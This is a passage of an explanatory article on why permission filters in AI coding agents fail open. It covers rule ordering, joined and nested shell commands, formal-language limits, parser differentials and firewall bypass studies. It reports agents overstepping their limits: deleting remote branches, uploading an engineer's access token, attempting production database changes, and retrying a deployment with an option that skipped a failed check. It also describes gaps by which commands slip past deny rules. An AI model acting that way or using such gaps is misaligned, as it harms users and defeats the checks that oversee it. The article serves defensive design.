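# Why permission filters in AI agents fail open on complex inputs

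## What is a permission filter, and when does it fail open?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. The model writes tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as run a shell command, edit a file or fetch a web page. The program carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. A permission filter is the code or model that decides, before a tool call runs, whether to allow it, deny it or ask a person. Filters matter most for coding agents, which often work on a programmer's own machine, where they can reach the programmer's files and passwords.

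To decide whether to allow a call, a permission filter has to work out what the call will do from its text. This is often easy, but it gets harder when the text is long, when commands are nested inside other commands, or when the meaning depends on something outside the text. If the filter misjudges such a call, or stops before it finishes analyzing it, it may let the call run, which engineers call failing open.

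Agents vary widely in how much filtering they do. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and counts safety and permissions among the seven subsystems about which every agent's designers must make some decision. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, has only limits on cost and number of steps. OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit what a process can do, regardless of the command's text.

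### The path of one call

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, makes a convenient case because its makers document the order of its checks in detail. Suppose the model produces a call for a shell command that runs a project's tests. Anthropic lists six steps between that call and its execution:

1. Hooks run. These are custom checks that a user or an organisation adds. A hook can deny the call or pass it on, and a hook's approval does not exempt the call from the deny and ask rules that follow.
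2. Claude Code compares the call with the deny rules. A match normally ends the matter, even in a session set to skip prompts.
3. Ask rules come next. A match sends the call to a person, or to a function that an application developer has supplied to answer in a person's place.
4. The permission mode applies. This session-wide setting may approve the call outright or pass it on.
5. A matching allow rule approves the call. Claude Code also approves some calls here without any rule, such as shell commands that only read.
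6. Anything still undecided goes to the person or the function.

A call reaches the executor, the program that carries it out, such as a shell, a file system or a web client, only after the permission filter allows it. The model takes no part in that decision. Instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts, but software outside the model enforces the rules.

A rule names a tool and usually gives a pattern for the text of the call. The order in which rules are checked doesn't depend on how narrow their patterns are. Anthropic explains that if a user denies every command of a cloud provider's tool and then allows one harmless subcommand, that subcommand is still blocked.

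Interactive sessions now start by default in what Anthropic calls auto mode, which sends most calls that would otherwise have produced a prompt to a model-based reviewer. This reviewer is a language model or classifier that judges a proposed action in place of fixed rules or a person. This pairing of prompts and AI review is common. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents, finds that the commercial ones tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

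### Soundness, and two ways to lose it

Some recent agent systems describe their filters as mathematical functions. *Agentao* (2026) defines one that takes a tool, its arguments, the current state and the active policy, and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. *Sema Code* (2026) defines a similar function that takes an operation and its session context, and returns allow, deny or request. A simpler function is enough to describe what can go wrong.

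Let X be the set of all tool calls. The filter is a function F from X to {deny, ask, allow}. The executor is a function E: for a call x, run while the machine is in state s, E(x, s) is the set of effects, such as files changed or data sent. Let P be the set of permitted effects. The filter is sound if, for every call x and every state s in which x might run,

F(x) = allow implies E(x, s) ⊆ P.

A filter is sound if every call it allows has only permitted effects. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a filter that denies everything is sound. It is harder to keep a filter sound while allowing most of the harmless calls that make an agent useful.

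The filter runs before the executor, so it has no access to the call's real effects, E(x, s). It must work from an estimate, M(x), of what the call might do, and allow the call only if M(x) ⊆ P. If the estimate always includes every real effect, the filter is sound, because E(x, s) ⊆ M(x) ⊆ P for every call it allows. An estimate that is too large causes some needless refusals, but one that omits even a single forbidden effect can make F return allow when it should not. When that happens, the filter finishes normally and its answer looks like any other approval.

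F can also fail to give an answer, because on some inputs it may crash, time out or reach a resource limit, which is a cap on the input's length, nesting depth or number of parts, or on the time F spends on it. The surrounding program must then choose what to do without an answer. If it proceeds, F gives no protection on those inputs, however carefully it was written.

A permission filter fails open when an action proceeds because the filter misread it, could not finish checking it, or crashed. It fails closed when it refuses any action that it cannot confirm the policy permits. A program can also escalate an undecided call to a person or a stronger reviewer.

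The established security definition of failing open is a little narrower. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as falling back, after an error, to a state less secure than the others available. That covers crashes and limits but not the misread call, which involves no error the program could detect. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", meaning to keep things running and support costs low. In its example, a network switch whose address table overflows may start broadcasting traffic to every connected machine, which keeps the network working but lets an eavesdropper read the traffic. A glossary from NIST, a US government agency, defines the opposite behaviour, *fail secure*, as ending system functions in a way that prevents the loss of a secure state.

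One product can contain several of these defaults. In Claude Code's Manual mode, where a person answers the prompts, a command of more than 10,000 characters always triggers a prompt because the analysis parses no more than that. When the model-based reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. By default, a hook that crashes doesn't block the action, though its author can choose to make it block. An agent as a whole therefore often can't be described as failing open or closed, because the default can change from one step of the path to the next.

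### Why "ask" is not a safe middle

Deny is the strictest outcome, followed by ask and then allow. Programs use this order to settle disagreements. For example, when several hooks return different decisions on the same call, Anthropic gives precedence to the strictest.

The order also gives a measure of failure, since errors that move a call towards allow reduce safety, while errors that move it towards deny reduce convenience. Changing deny to ask is already a partial failure, because an action that someone had decided to forbid can now go ahead if one person approves one prompt, and people approve most of the prompts they get. If nobody is there to answer, the outcome depends on how the program handles an unanswered prompt.

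Suppose a user has denied a certain program and the model calls it in a form that the deny rule does not match. No other rule applies, and the command is not on the read-only list. From the documentation of Anthropic, the result depends on the session:

| Session | What becomes of the missed call |
|---|---|
| Manual mode with a person present | Claude Code shows a prompt |
| Auto mode | The model-based reviewer decides |
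| "Don't ask" mode | Claude Code denies the call |
| Non-interactive run with no mode or approval function set | Claude Code denies the call |
| Bypass mode | The call runs, unless it is one of the actions that no mode approves automatically |

In bypass mode, a command that should have been denied is allowed if the filter misses the match. Qoder, another coding agent, also behaves differently depending on the mode. When it runs without a user interface, it denies any command it would otherwise ask about, unless the user has chosen bypass mode, which its makers recommend only for trusted scenarios. Whether an unattended agent is safe against this kind of miss therefore depends on a setting unrelated to how well the filter reads commands.

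### Two joined commands

A shell can run several commands in sequence from one line, with an operator between them. For example, a user might allow only a command that lists the files in a folder, and the model might then produce one call that lists the files and then creates an empty folder. We'll call the listing command a, the folder-creating command b, and the joined line a+b.

A filter that checks only the start of the line matches the listing command to the allow rule and returns allow. The shell then runs both commands, and b creates a new folder. Creating a folder is not in P, so the filter is unsound. The new folder did no harm, but the filter never checked b and would have allowed any other command in its place.

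The repair is to split the line, check each part and return the strictest result:

F(a+b) = min(F(a), F(b)), where deny < ask < allow.

Here F(a) is allow and F(b) is ask, so the user gets a prompt. Claude Code works this way. According to Anthropic, every part needs approval before the whole line can run without a prompt, while a single part that matches a deny or ask rule triggers that rule. If the line ends in a joining operator with nothing after it, Claude Code treats the line as unparseable, and an allow rule written for its parts cannot approve it. All this assumes that the filter and the shell split the line into commands at the same points.

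### Length, nesting and indirection

People use "complex" for several properties of an input that strain a filter in different ways.

Length is the simplest kind of complexity. A line of a thousand plain commands contains nothing hard to understand, but checking it takes work, and every practical filter limits how much it checks. Input over that limit mostly leaves the filter without an answer, and the risk lies in what the program does next.

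Nesting means one structure inside another, such as a command whose output becomes part of another command, or a command in the body of a loop. Even a very short input can contain it. To estimate the effects correctly, the filter must follow the nesting as deep as the executor does. Claude Code applies its deny and ask rules to nested commands. Before it compares a command with the rules, it also strips certain wrappers, which are programs that run another program named in their arguments. But Anthropic's list of wrappers is fixed and omits the tools developers use to run commands inside a prepared environment, so a broad allow rule for one of those tools approves any command that follows its name.

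Indirection means that the meaning of the text is fixed only at run time. The text may refer to a variable, a script on disk or a web address that redirects elsewhere. In the notation above, E(x, s) depends heavily on s, and the filter has only x. More time or a better parser does not help if the missing fact is not in the text. The filter can look up some of the state, as Claude Code does when it follows symbolic links in a file path, or it can refuse. By default, Claude Code's model-based reviewer blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder tree when the target is a variable that is never assigned in the conversation the reviewer receives. Anthropic's reason is that without the assignment it is impossible to tell what the command would delete. The block clears once the model writes the actual path into the command.

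Real inputs combine all of these properties. A long script can contain nested loops over variables, which makes it hard to tell which property caused the filter to fail.

### Principles from 1975

The problem of checking requests before they take effect is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which apply directly to permission filters.

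Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, designers should base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. The argument is that a faulty mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to refuse access, so someone soon complains, while one that lists what to exclude tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

Claude Code has both allow and deny rules, and the same misreading affects them differently. Anthropic describes an allow rule meant to restrict a download tool to GitHub's addresses. If the address is in a variable, the rule doesn't match and the user gets an unnecessary prompt. A deny rule with the same gap would also miss the call, which would then continue to the later steps. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny or ask rule for shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program". Saltzer and Schroeder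 wrote that permission-based mechanisms *tend* to fail safely, but allow rules can also fail open. For example, a wildcard in place of the word that determines what a program does can permit far more than intended.

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. A permission filter is weaker because it checks calls, and one call can lead to any number of accesses. When an agent starts a script, the filter checks the command that starts it but not the files the script then opens. Claude Code's deny rules for reading and editing do not apply to those accesses, and Anthropic directs users to the sandbox to restrict them. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since authority may change in the meantime. Claude Code's file tools address a related problem by confirming, when they open an approved file, that its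 path still leads to the location the check approved.

### Where dangerous calls come from

Permission filters are needed because agents do not always make sensible calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several reasons for this. One is honest error, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Another is overeager action, where the agent works towards the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic attributes three incidents in its internal log to overeagerness: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a production database.

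Prompt injection is a different problem, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a file or web page, to redirect what it does. Anthropic also lists a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, but wrote that it was not seeing this in practice.

The definition of soundness does not mention motive, and Anthropic likewise observes that the defence in every case is to block the action. But the source of a dangerous action affects how likely a given gap is to matter. An agent that makes an honest mistake hits a gap by accident, because the task happened to call for a long or nested command. An overeager agent may push harder. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. An attacker who injects an instruction can study the filter beforehand and choose the input, so a gap's rarity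 offers little protection, even if it comes up only once in a million ordinary calls. Ordinary use will not have revealed the gap either, because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, normal use does not usually include attempts at improper access.

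## Which inputs can a filter fully understand?

Ordinary use rarely exposes the gaps in a filter, so its designers need another way to tell which inputs it reads correctly. Formal language theory, which classifies sets of strings by how hard it is to check whether a string belongs to them, offers part of the answer. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, applies this theory to software that receives untrusted input. Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and colleagues argued for this approach in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, a 2011 technical report that became a journal article in 2013.

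Their thesis is that the inputs a program accepts form a language, meaning a set of strings that is usually infinite. The code that checks those inputs is a recognizer, a procedure that decides whether an input belongs to the language. According to the research project's website, LANGSEC, the recognizer must have as much computing power as the language requires. In Farrow's *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (2020), Bratus compares programmers with other engineers. A bridge designer plans for a known maximum wind speed, but a parser has to withstand any input, so its safety depends on predicting its behaviour on every possible string.

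Two questions about languages matter for permission filters. The membership question is whether a given string belongs to a language, and a filter must answer it before it can evaluate a call. The equivalence question is whether two recognizers accept exactly the same strings, and a designer would like to answer it for the filter and the executor. A question is decidable if some algorithm answers every case correctly in finite time, and undecidable otherwise.

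### From fixed patterns to full programs

The Chomsky hierarchy, named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, ranks languages by the weakest machine that can recognize them.

Regular languages are the simplest. A finite automaton recognizes them by reading the input once from left to right and moving between a fixed number of states, which are its only memory. *Automata, languages, and grammars* (Moore, 2019) gives the example of strings of a's and b's that never contain two b's in a row. Three states are enough: the last letter was not b, the last letter was b, or two b's in a row have already appeared. Dates in a fixed format and the wildcard patterns in most permission rules are also regular.

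Recognizing a deterministic context-free language also requires a stack, a pile of symbols where the machine can see and remove only the top one. With a stack, the machine is called a deterministic pushdown automaton, and it can match each closing bracket to the latest one still open. JSON, a text format for nested data that many agents use for tool calls, is one such language. It is easy to recognize, but one of its text fields may contain an entire shell script, and recognizing the JSON does not check the script.

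Some context-free languages need a nondeterministic pushdown automaton, which can have several possible moves at each step and accepts if any sequence of moves succeeds. Palindromes, which read the same backwards, are an example. To check one with a stack, the machine has to start removing letters at the middle of the word, but it can't detect the middle on a single pass. A context-free grammar can also be ambiguous, meaning it gives one string two structures. Moore's example from English is "the bright little girls' school", where each adjective could describe either noun.

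Context-sensitive languages need a linear bounded automaton, which can move back and forth over the input and overwrite it but has no other working space. One example is checking that someone has typed the same new password twice, if passwords can be any length. A stack returns letters in reverse order, so it doesn't help compare two copies written in the same direction. Sassaman and colleagues also put most network protocols in this class, because a length field at the start of a message determines how to read the rest. A fixed-size length field can express only finitely many lengths, so a finite automaton could handle it, but a 32-bit field might require billions of states.

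The recursively enumerable languages, at the top, require a Turing machine, an abstract computer with unlimited memory. The set of all programs that eventually stop is one such language. Running a program can confirm that it stops, but while it is still running, an observer may never be able to conclude that it won't.

| Class | Is membership decidable? | Is equivalence decidable? |
|---|---|---|
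| Regular | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Yes | Yes |
| General context-free | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Yes, but often at great cost | No |
| Recursively enumerable | No | No |

### Comparing two recognizers

A finite test can determine whether two finite automata recognize the same regular language. Moore shows that if two deterministic finite automata with m and n states recognize different languages, they disagree on some string shorter than mn symbols. Running both at once produces at most mn pairs of states, and the shortest route to a disagreement never visits the same pair twice. Automata with three and four states that agree on every string of up to 11 symbols therefore agree on all strings.

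A program can compare two general context-free grammars string by string, but no computable formula gives a length at which it can safely stop, as Makarov explains in *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved* (2022). The program will eventually find a difference if there is one, but it can't confirm that there is none. Equivalence may still be provable for particular pairs of grammars, though no method can settle the question for every pair.

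Equivalence is decidable for deterministic context-free languages, but only just. Géraud Sénizergues proved this around the turn of the millennium in a 159-page paper. *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018) gives an alternative proof of a more general result, partly because existing proofs are so hard to follow. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016), Momot, Bratus and colleagues concede that developers can hardly verify real parsers this way.

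Sassaman and colleagues mistakenly treat every unambiguous context-free grammar as deterministic. Moore's counterexample is the set of strings with a block of a's followed by either the same number of b's or twice as many. This set has an unambiguous grammar, but no deterministic pushdown automaton recognizes it. Makarov described equivalence for unambiguous grammars as unsolved, and *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars* (2023) also lists it as open. Removing ambiguity from a format therefore doesn't guarantee a method for comparing its parsers.

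A filter is sound if the policy permits every string it accepts, even if the filter also rejects some permitted strings. Checking this means deciding containment rather than equivalence, and Moore notes that containment is undecidable even between two deterministic context-free languages. It becomes decidable if the policy is a regular language, because an algorithm can then construct the set of accepted strings that violate the policy and test whether that set is empty. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the policy regular even when the inputs are nested.

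### Counting brackets with finite memory

No finite automaton can track unlimited nesting. Suppose one with n states accepts a string of round brackets exactly when the brackets balance. There are n + 1 strings made up of zero to n opening brackets and nothing else. The automaton has only n states, so two of these strings, with i and j brackets, must leave it in the same state.

Adding i closing brackets to each string balances the one that began with i opening brackets but not the other. The automaton was in the same state before it read the closing brackets in both cases, so it either accepts both strings or rejects both, and is wrong about one of them. More states only move the failure to a greater depth.

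If a checker can count only to depth 3, its programmer could handle a deeper opening bracket by leaving the count at 3 or by switching the checker to a permanent "too deep" state. The table shows what each version does with four opening brackets followed by three closing ones.

| Symbol | True depth | Count that stays at 3 | Count with a "too deep" state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ( | 2 | 2 | 2 |
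| ( | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ( | 4 | 3 | too deep |
| ) | 3 | 2 | too deep |
| ) | 2 | 1 | too deep |
| ) | 1 | 0 | too deep |

The version whose count stays at 3 when the brackets go deeper ends at 0, so it accepts the string even though one bracket is still open. A filter with this fault would treat the text that follows as outside the brackets when it is inside them. The other version reports that the input is too deep, so the surrounding program can refuse it. If the program lets the input through anyway, it fails open even though the checker correctly reported its limit.

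Any cap on nesting depth replaces the nested language with an approximation that a finite automaton can recognize, the strings nested no deeper than the cap. With one kind of bracket, a cap of d requires only d + 1 counts and a state for rejected input. With k kinds, the automaton must also track which kinds are open and in what order, which takes 1 + k + k² + … + kᵈ states. For three kinds and a depth of 10, that is 88,573 states. A stack needs only ten entries to track the same brackets, so parsers normally use one, but its depth is also capped because computer memory is finite.

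Sassaman and colleagues found a case where designers had assumed that deep nesting would not matter. Several tools for protecting databases from injection attacks, in which text supplied by a user changes the structure of a query, modelled the acceptable queries as a finite automaton. The designers of one tool wrote that, in practice, they had not found the kind of recursion that would make this model imprecise. Sassaman and colleagues found it in four places in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, including rules for balancing parentheses and for placing one statement inside another. The tools had done well on standard test suites, and the paper doesn't report an attack that defeated them, but it does show that their model was weaker than the language it was supposed to check.

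### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even a filter that parses a script perfectly may be unable to tell what the script will do. Many programming languages have grammars that are context-free or nearly so, and a compiler can check a program's form quickly, but checking its form is not enough to predict its behaviour.

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. A similar argument applies to effects such as deleting a file. Suppose an algorithm could always tell from a script's text whether running it would delete a file. To find out whether some program Q ever stops, one could write a script that runs Q in a simulation with no access to real files and then deletes a file. That script deletes a file exactly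 when Q stops, so the algorithm could tell whether any given program stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle an algorithm could settle these questions for them, but Momot and colleagues point out that the computation would usually be far too large to be practical.

The theorem rules out a filter that always finishes, blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A filter can still answer questions about a program's text, such as how long it is or whether it contains a certain word. It can also fully analyse programs written in a restricted language, such as one with no loops and a fixed list of operations. It can analyse programs in an unrestricted language too, if it is allowed to answer "unknown".

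When a conservative filter can't bound what a call might do, its estimate M(x) has to include every possible effect, so it can't allow the call and returns "unknown". For example, it might allow a script only if each line is a command from a short list with all its arguments written out. It would then return "unknown" for a script that computes a folder's name before listing the folder, and a program that fails closed would refuse the script even though it is harmless.

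Better analysis can reduce these needless refusals but never eliminate them. A sound filter that always finishes must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and get the perfect filter that Rice's theorem rules out. Users care more about how often those programs come up in their work, which the theorem doesn't determine.

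### Where parsers go wrong in practice

Many input-handling failures involve languages that a program could have recognized completely. Momot and colleagues attribute some of them to shotgun parsing, in which programmers scatter checks through the code that acts on the input. For example, a program might carry out each file operation in a list as it reads it, and discover at the sixth that the list is malformed. It is then too late to reject the input, because the first five operations have already run. A permission filter would make the same mistake if it let the first command on a line start before it had read the rest. The remedy is to check the whole input before acting on any of it.

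Shotgun parsing is one of seven error classes in their taxonomy:

| Error class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | The program acts on input before it has finished checking it | The web framework Rails left the checking of file paths to the operating system |
| Non-minimalist input handling | The input code has more computing power than the task needs | The search engine Elasticsearch accepted scripts in a general-purpose language and tried to clean them |
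| Language beyond deterministic context-free | Validity depends on context that is hard to track | Adobe Reader missed a bounds check on an image format that could move its own writing position |
| Differing interpretations | Two components read one input differently | Android's signature checker and installer disagreed about a package's contents |
| Incomplete specification | The standard leaves some inputs undefined | A specification said little about when part of an encryption key could travel unencrypted |
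| Overloaded field | One field has two purposes | In a time-synchronisation protocol, the field naming a key could also mean that no authentication was required |
| Permissive processing | The program accepts input it could have identified as invalid | In the Heartbleed bug, the encryption library OpenSSL processed messages shorter than their stated length |

To estimate how much these errors matter, Momot and colleagues reviewed all 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities added to the public CVE catalogue between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that avoiding the seven errors in the library's design would have prevented 35 of them, or 74.5%. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. Most of the other 12 involved cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations.

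The count covers one library, and the people who classified the bugs also devised the categories. They attributed none of the 47 bugs to a language more complex than deterministic context-free. The survey is therefore better evidence for fully checking input and rejecting anything invalid than for the LangSec limit on grammar complexity.

### Being definite about what to accept

Permissive processing dates to the early 1980s, when Jon Postel, one of the designers of the internet's protocols, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This robustness principle helped programs written by different people work together despite small errors, but it also let programs accept inputs whose meaning no specification had defined.

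In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) proposed replacing Postel's principle with the rule "Be definite about what you accept." They advised programmers to define valid input as a formal language, generate the recognizer from its grammar, and give the input code no more computing power than it needs. *The Postel Principle Patch* presents the change as a program edit that deletes the old rule and inserts the new one. It also recommends keeping formats regular or at most context-free, without length fields.

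The three authors describe their proposal as a stricter reading of Postel's principle, since an early version asked programs to tolerate errors only "where the meaning is still clear". They also accept some flexibility. For example, a program can safely tolerate an unfamiliar error code in a fixed-length field, because the code doesn't change how the program reads the rest of the message.

Others have also tried to limit the principle. Eric Allman sought a middle ground in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (Communications of the ACM). Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus largely agreed with him but argued that a middle ground is possible only for protocols with simple message formats. Thomson (2017), in *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, accepted that accepting input liberally helps programs work together, but warned of long-term harm and recommended actively maintaining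 protocols instead.

A liberal permission filter might repair a malformed command and then judge the repaired version. But the executor might repair the command differently or run it unrepaired. Momot and colleagues advise against such repairs. For example, they say a program should reject an input that lacks its closing marker rather than add one. Claude Code is definite in this sense when it does not let an allow rule approve a line that ends in a dangling operator.

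### When the input language is already fixed

Few designers can choose their input language freely. Databases, browsers and shells existed long before the filters placed in front of them, and users expect their existing files and commands to keep working. In the LangSec literature, Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that length fields are common in network protocols, so a rule against them would exclude much of the existing internet. Bratus told Farrow that validating legacy formats can become intractable.

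For new formats, Momot and colleagues reply that it is "virtually never necessary" to go beyond what a deterministic pushdown automaton can check. That doesn't help someone who has to filter an old format, so Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues recommend accepting only a safe subset of the language in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011). Their example is SQL, a database language that became as powerful as a Turing machine when it gained a clause for recursive queries. No filter can decide what every SQL query will do, but an application usually needs only a few kinds of query, which a simple grammar can describe.

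Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson presented a tool called Dejector in 2005 that works this way. It starts with queries the application is known to need, keeps only the parts of the database's grammar that produce them, and generates a recognizer from those parts. The recognizer rejects any query with a different structure. Dejector takes its grammar directly from PostgreSQL, so the filter and the database parse queries the same way, but Dejector has to match the exact version of the database's parser. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* describes the safe-subset approach as complete protection against SQL injection. That protection covers only the structure of queries, so if the list of approved queries is too broad, the filter will still pass requests for data that a user shouldn't see.

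The LangSec paper *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* argues that adding a monitor to a vulnerable system often replaces one undecidable problem with another, because the monitor must interpret every input the same way the system does. A permission filter in front of a shell has this problem because the shell accepts a full programming language. The task is much easier if the filter allows only a subset of that language, because the filter and the shell then have to agree only on the allowed commands.

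How well this works for an agent depends on how much of its useful work fits into the subset. Agent developers have an advantage over someone filtering an old database because they design many of the agent's tools themselves. A file-editing tool that takes a path and replacement text has a far simpler input language than a shell command that makes the same edit. Momot and colleagues similarly think a small, purpose-built query language would almost certainly have avoided the flaw in Elasticsearch.

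## What happens when the filter and the executor read an input differently?

Limiting a filter to a small set of commands works only if the executor and the filter interpret those commands the same way. A parser differential occurs when two components interpret the same input differently. It can defeat a permission filter even when all the filter's rules are correct.

Let A(x) be the meaning that the filter's parser finds in a call x, and B(x) the meaning that the executor's parser finds. The disagreement set D contains every input on which the two differ:

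D = {x : A(x) ≠ B(x)}

The filter applies a rule R to its own reading of the input, A(x), so its decision is F(x) = R(A(x)). The executor acts on a separate reading, B(x). Outside D the two readings match, so a correct rule gives a correct decision. Inside D they differ, so the executor carries out an action that the filter never checked.

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (Ali and Smith) describes a web shop program from 2000 that had this fault. To serve only web pages, the program checked that each requested file name had the right ending. Its Perl code treated a null character (a byte with the value zero) as ordinary text, but the function that opened the file treated it as the end of the name. A name could therefore pass the check and still lead to a private file. A stricter list of endings would not have helped, because the check and the function would still have read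 the name differently.

Many disagreements are harmless because the filter refuses the call anyway or the policy permits both readings. An input x in D, the set of inputs that the filter and executor read differently, is dangerous only if R allows the filter's reading A(x) and the effects of the executor's reading B(x) fall outside the permitted set P. Adding an allow rule to the policy can therefore make a harmless disagreement dangerous. If D is empty, no policy has this problem.

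### From network monitors to certificates

An intrusion detection system reads copies of the packets that cross a network and raises an alarm when they match a known attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that such a monitor has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet. If the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver discards, its copy of the message contains extra text, which they call insertion. If the monitor discards a packet that the receiver accepts, its copy has a gap, which they call evasion. Either error can hide a forbidden word from a text search, because the word never appears intact in the monitor's copy.

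Making a monitor stricter reduces insertions but increases evasions, so the monitor has to interpret packets as the particular receiver does. This may be impossible from the packets alone. For example, operating systems of the time differed in how they handled a message that arrived in overlapping fragments. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux and several others preferred the newer data in some cases. The same fragments could therefore produce different messages on two machines in one office.

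Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial network monitors and found all four vulnerable to every type of attack they describe. They also called these monitors inherently "fail-open" because traffic keeps flowing if the monitor crashes. A permission filter is better placed because it acts before the call runs. It can block an input that has two plausible readings, whereas a passive monitor has to assume one of them.

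The LangSec researchers Sassaman and colleagues compare parsers by giving two implementations of a format the same input and starting state. Their method then lists the differences between the parse trees, which show how each parser divided the input into nested parts. A difference may come from a programming mistake or from a point the specification leaves open.

Researchers have found differences in how software reads the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls the named site and then signs the certificate. In one case, the authority's software used a text format in which a name can contain a null character, but some browsers treated the null as the end of the name. Someone who controlled one site could get a certificate that the authority had properly checked for that site, and these browsers would accept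 it for a different site because they read a different name.

### Why parsers disagree

Ali and Smith trace 18 published cases to eight root causes. Some are ordinary bugs. In one Android case, the program that verified an app's contents read a length field as a signed number, so a large enough length became negative and the verifier examined the wrong bytes. The program that extracted the app read the length correctly.

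The filter and executor can also read an input differently when neither has a bug. The JSON standard recommends but does not require unique names within an object, and parsers differ over which value they keep when a name appears twice. Web software differs in the same way over repeated URL parameters. Go's standard library is documented to return the first value, and the Python framework Django is documented to return the last. If an agent's filter and executor use different JSON libraries, the filter could check one file path and the executor could open another.

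Two programs can parse an input into identical trees and still interpret it differently. At the code-hosting company GitLab, a front server was supposed to rewrite every upload request of a certain type before passing it on. Some web frameworks accept a header that overrides a request's type. The front server ignored that header and the back server applied it, so a request could reach the back server as an upload without being rewritten. Comparing the two parse trees would not have exposed the problem, because the servers parsed the header the same way but interpreted it differently.

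The survey also found that input that components read differently is often invalid. In the video-calling service Zoom, two components accepted the same malformed character, but one read it as a single character and the other as three, so they put the boundary between chat messages in different places. The fix added a missing validity check. This supports the LangSec advice to reject invalid input, though that advice wouldn't have helped in the GitLab case, where the request was well formed.

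People misread input too, and Ali and Smith count these misreadings as a type of differential. In a 2022 malware campaign, attackers named an attached file so that a PDF reader's warning read as if the file had been verified. An agent's permission prompt could mislead people in the same way if it displays file names or command text that an attacker chose. Escalating a call to a person therefore adds another reader who may interpret it differently from the executor.

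### Evidence from web application firewalls

A web application firewall parses each request before it reaches a website and blocks those that match known attacks. Like a permission filter, it has to interpret its input the same way as the program behind it. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these firewalls in front of small applications built with popular web frameworks such as Flask, Laravel and Spring Boot. The firewalls were AWS WAF, Microsoft Azure WAF, Google Cloud Armor, Cloudflare and the open-source ModSecurity.

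The test requests came from a fuzzer, a program that generates many variations of an input. Each request carried a simple, well-known attack that the firewalls' standard rules would block. The fuzzer varied the structure around the attack without changing the attack text, so any request that got through did so because the firewall had parsed it incorrectly or stopped parsing it.

The researchers counted a bypass only if the framework behind the firewall could still parse the request and recover the attack. They estimate that without this condition, more than half of the altered requests might have counted, because most of the firewalls fail open by letting through malformed requests that they can't parse. The frameworks usually reject such requests, and in those cases the framework, not the firewall, protects the site.

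After several hours of fuzzing and 373,670 requests, the team removed any bypass that contained unnecessary changes. That left 1,207 bypasses, which they sorted into 24 classes.

| Request format | Bypasses | Classes | Typical points of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipart, used for forms and file uploads | 351 | 12 | Where one part ends and the next begins; headers inside a part |
| XML | 299 | 7 | Where the declared structure closes; fields outside it |
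| JSON | 557 | 5 | Stray characters in or around field names; a missing or damaged format header |

In one multipart class, for example, the firewall and the framework used different markers to separate the parts. An internet standard lets a sender split a long value into pieces. The framework joined the pieces to get the marker, but the firewall ignored them and so looked for the parts in the wrong places.

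According to the paper's abstract, the bypasses affected all five firewalls, but the results list none for AWS WAF. Every framework was open to at least one bypass. Akhavani and colleagues removed redundant cases and counted each pairing of firewall and framework separately, so the total is not an error rate. They used default settings and tested only version 1.1 of HTTP, the web's request protocol.

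An attacker may be able to choose which format the firewall has to parse. The researchers took 100 password-reset pages from popular websites, excluded about half for practical reasons, and re-sent the ordinary form requests in multipart format. More than 90% of the sites they tested accepted both formats. The sample was only a few dozen sites, but the result suggests that a site can be exposed through a format its pages never use.

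All affected vendors acknowledged the findings. Google classified the problem as "Insecure by Default" and paid a reward. Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and said it was working on a fix. ModSecurity acknowledged all the bypasses reported to it. Microsoft acknowledged the bypasses in the rule set that was its default during the study, and was already replacing that rule set with a newer one that addresses them.

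### Average errors and chosen ones

Suppose a filter misreads each construct in an input, such as a quoted string or a nested command, with probability 0.001, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one misreading among n constructs is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

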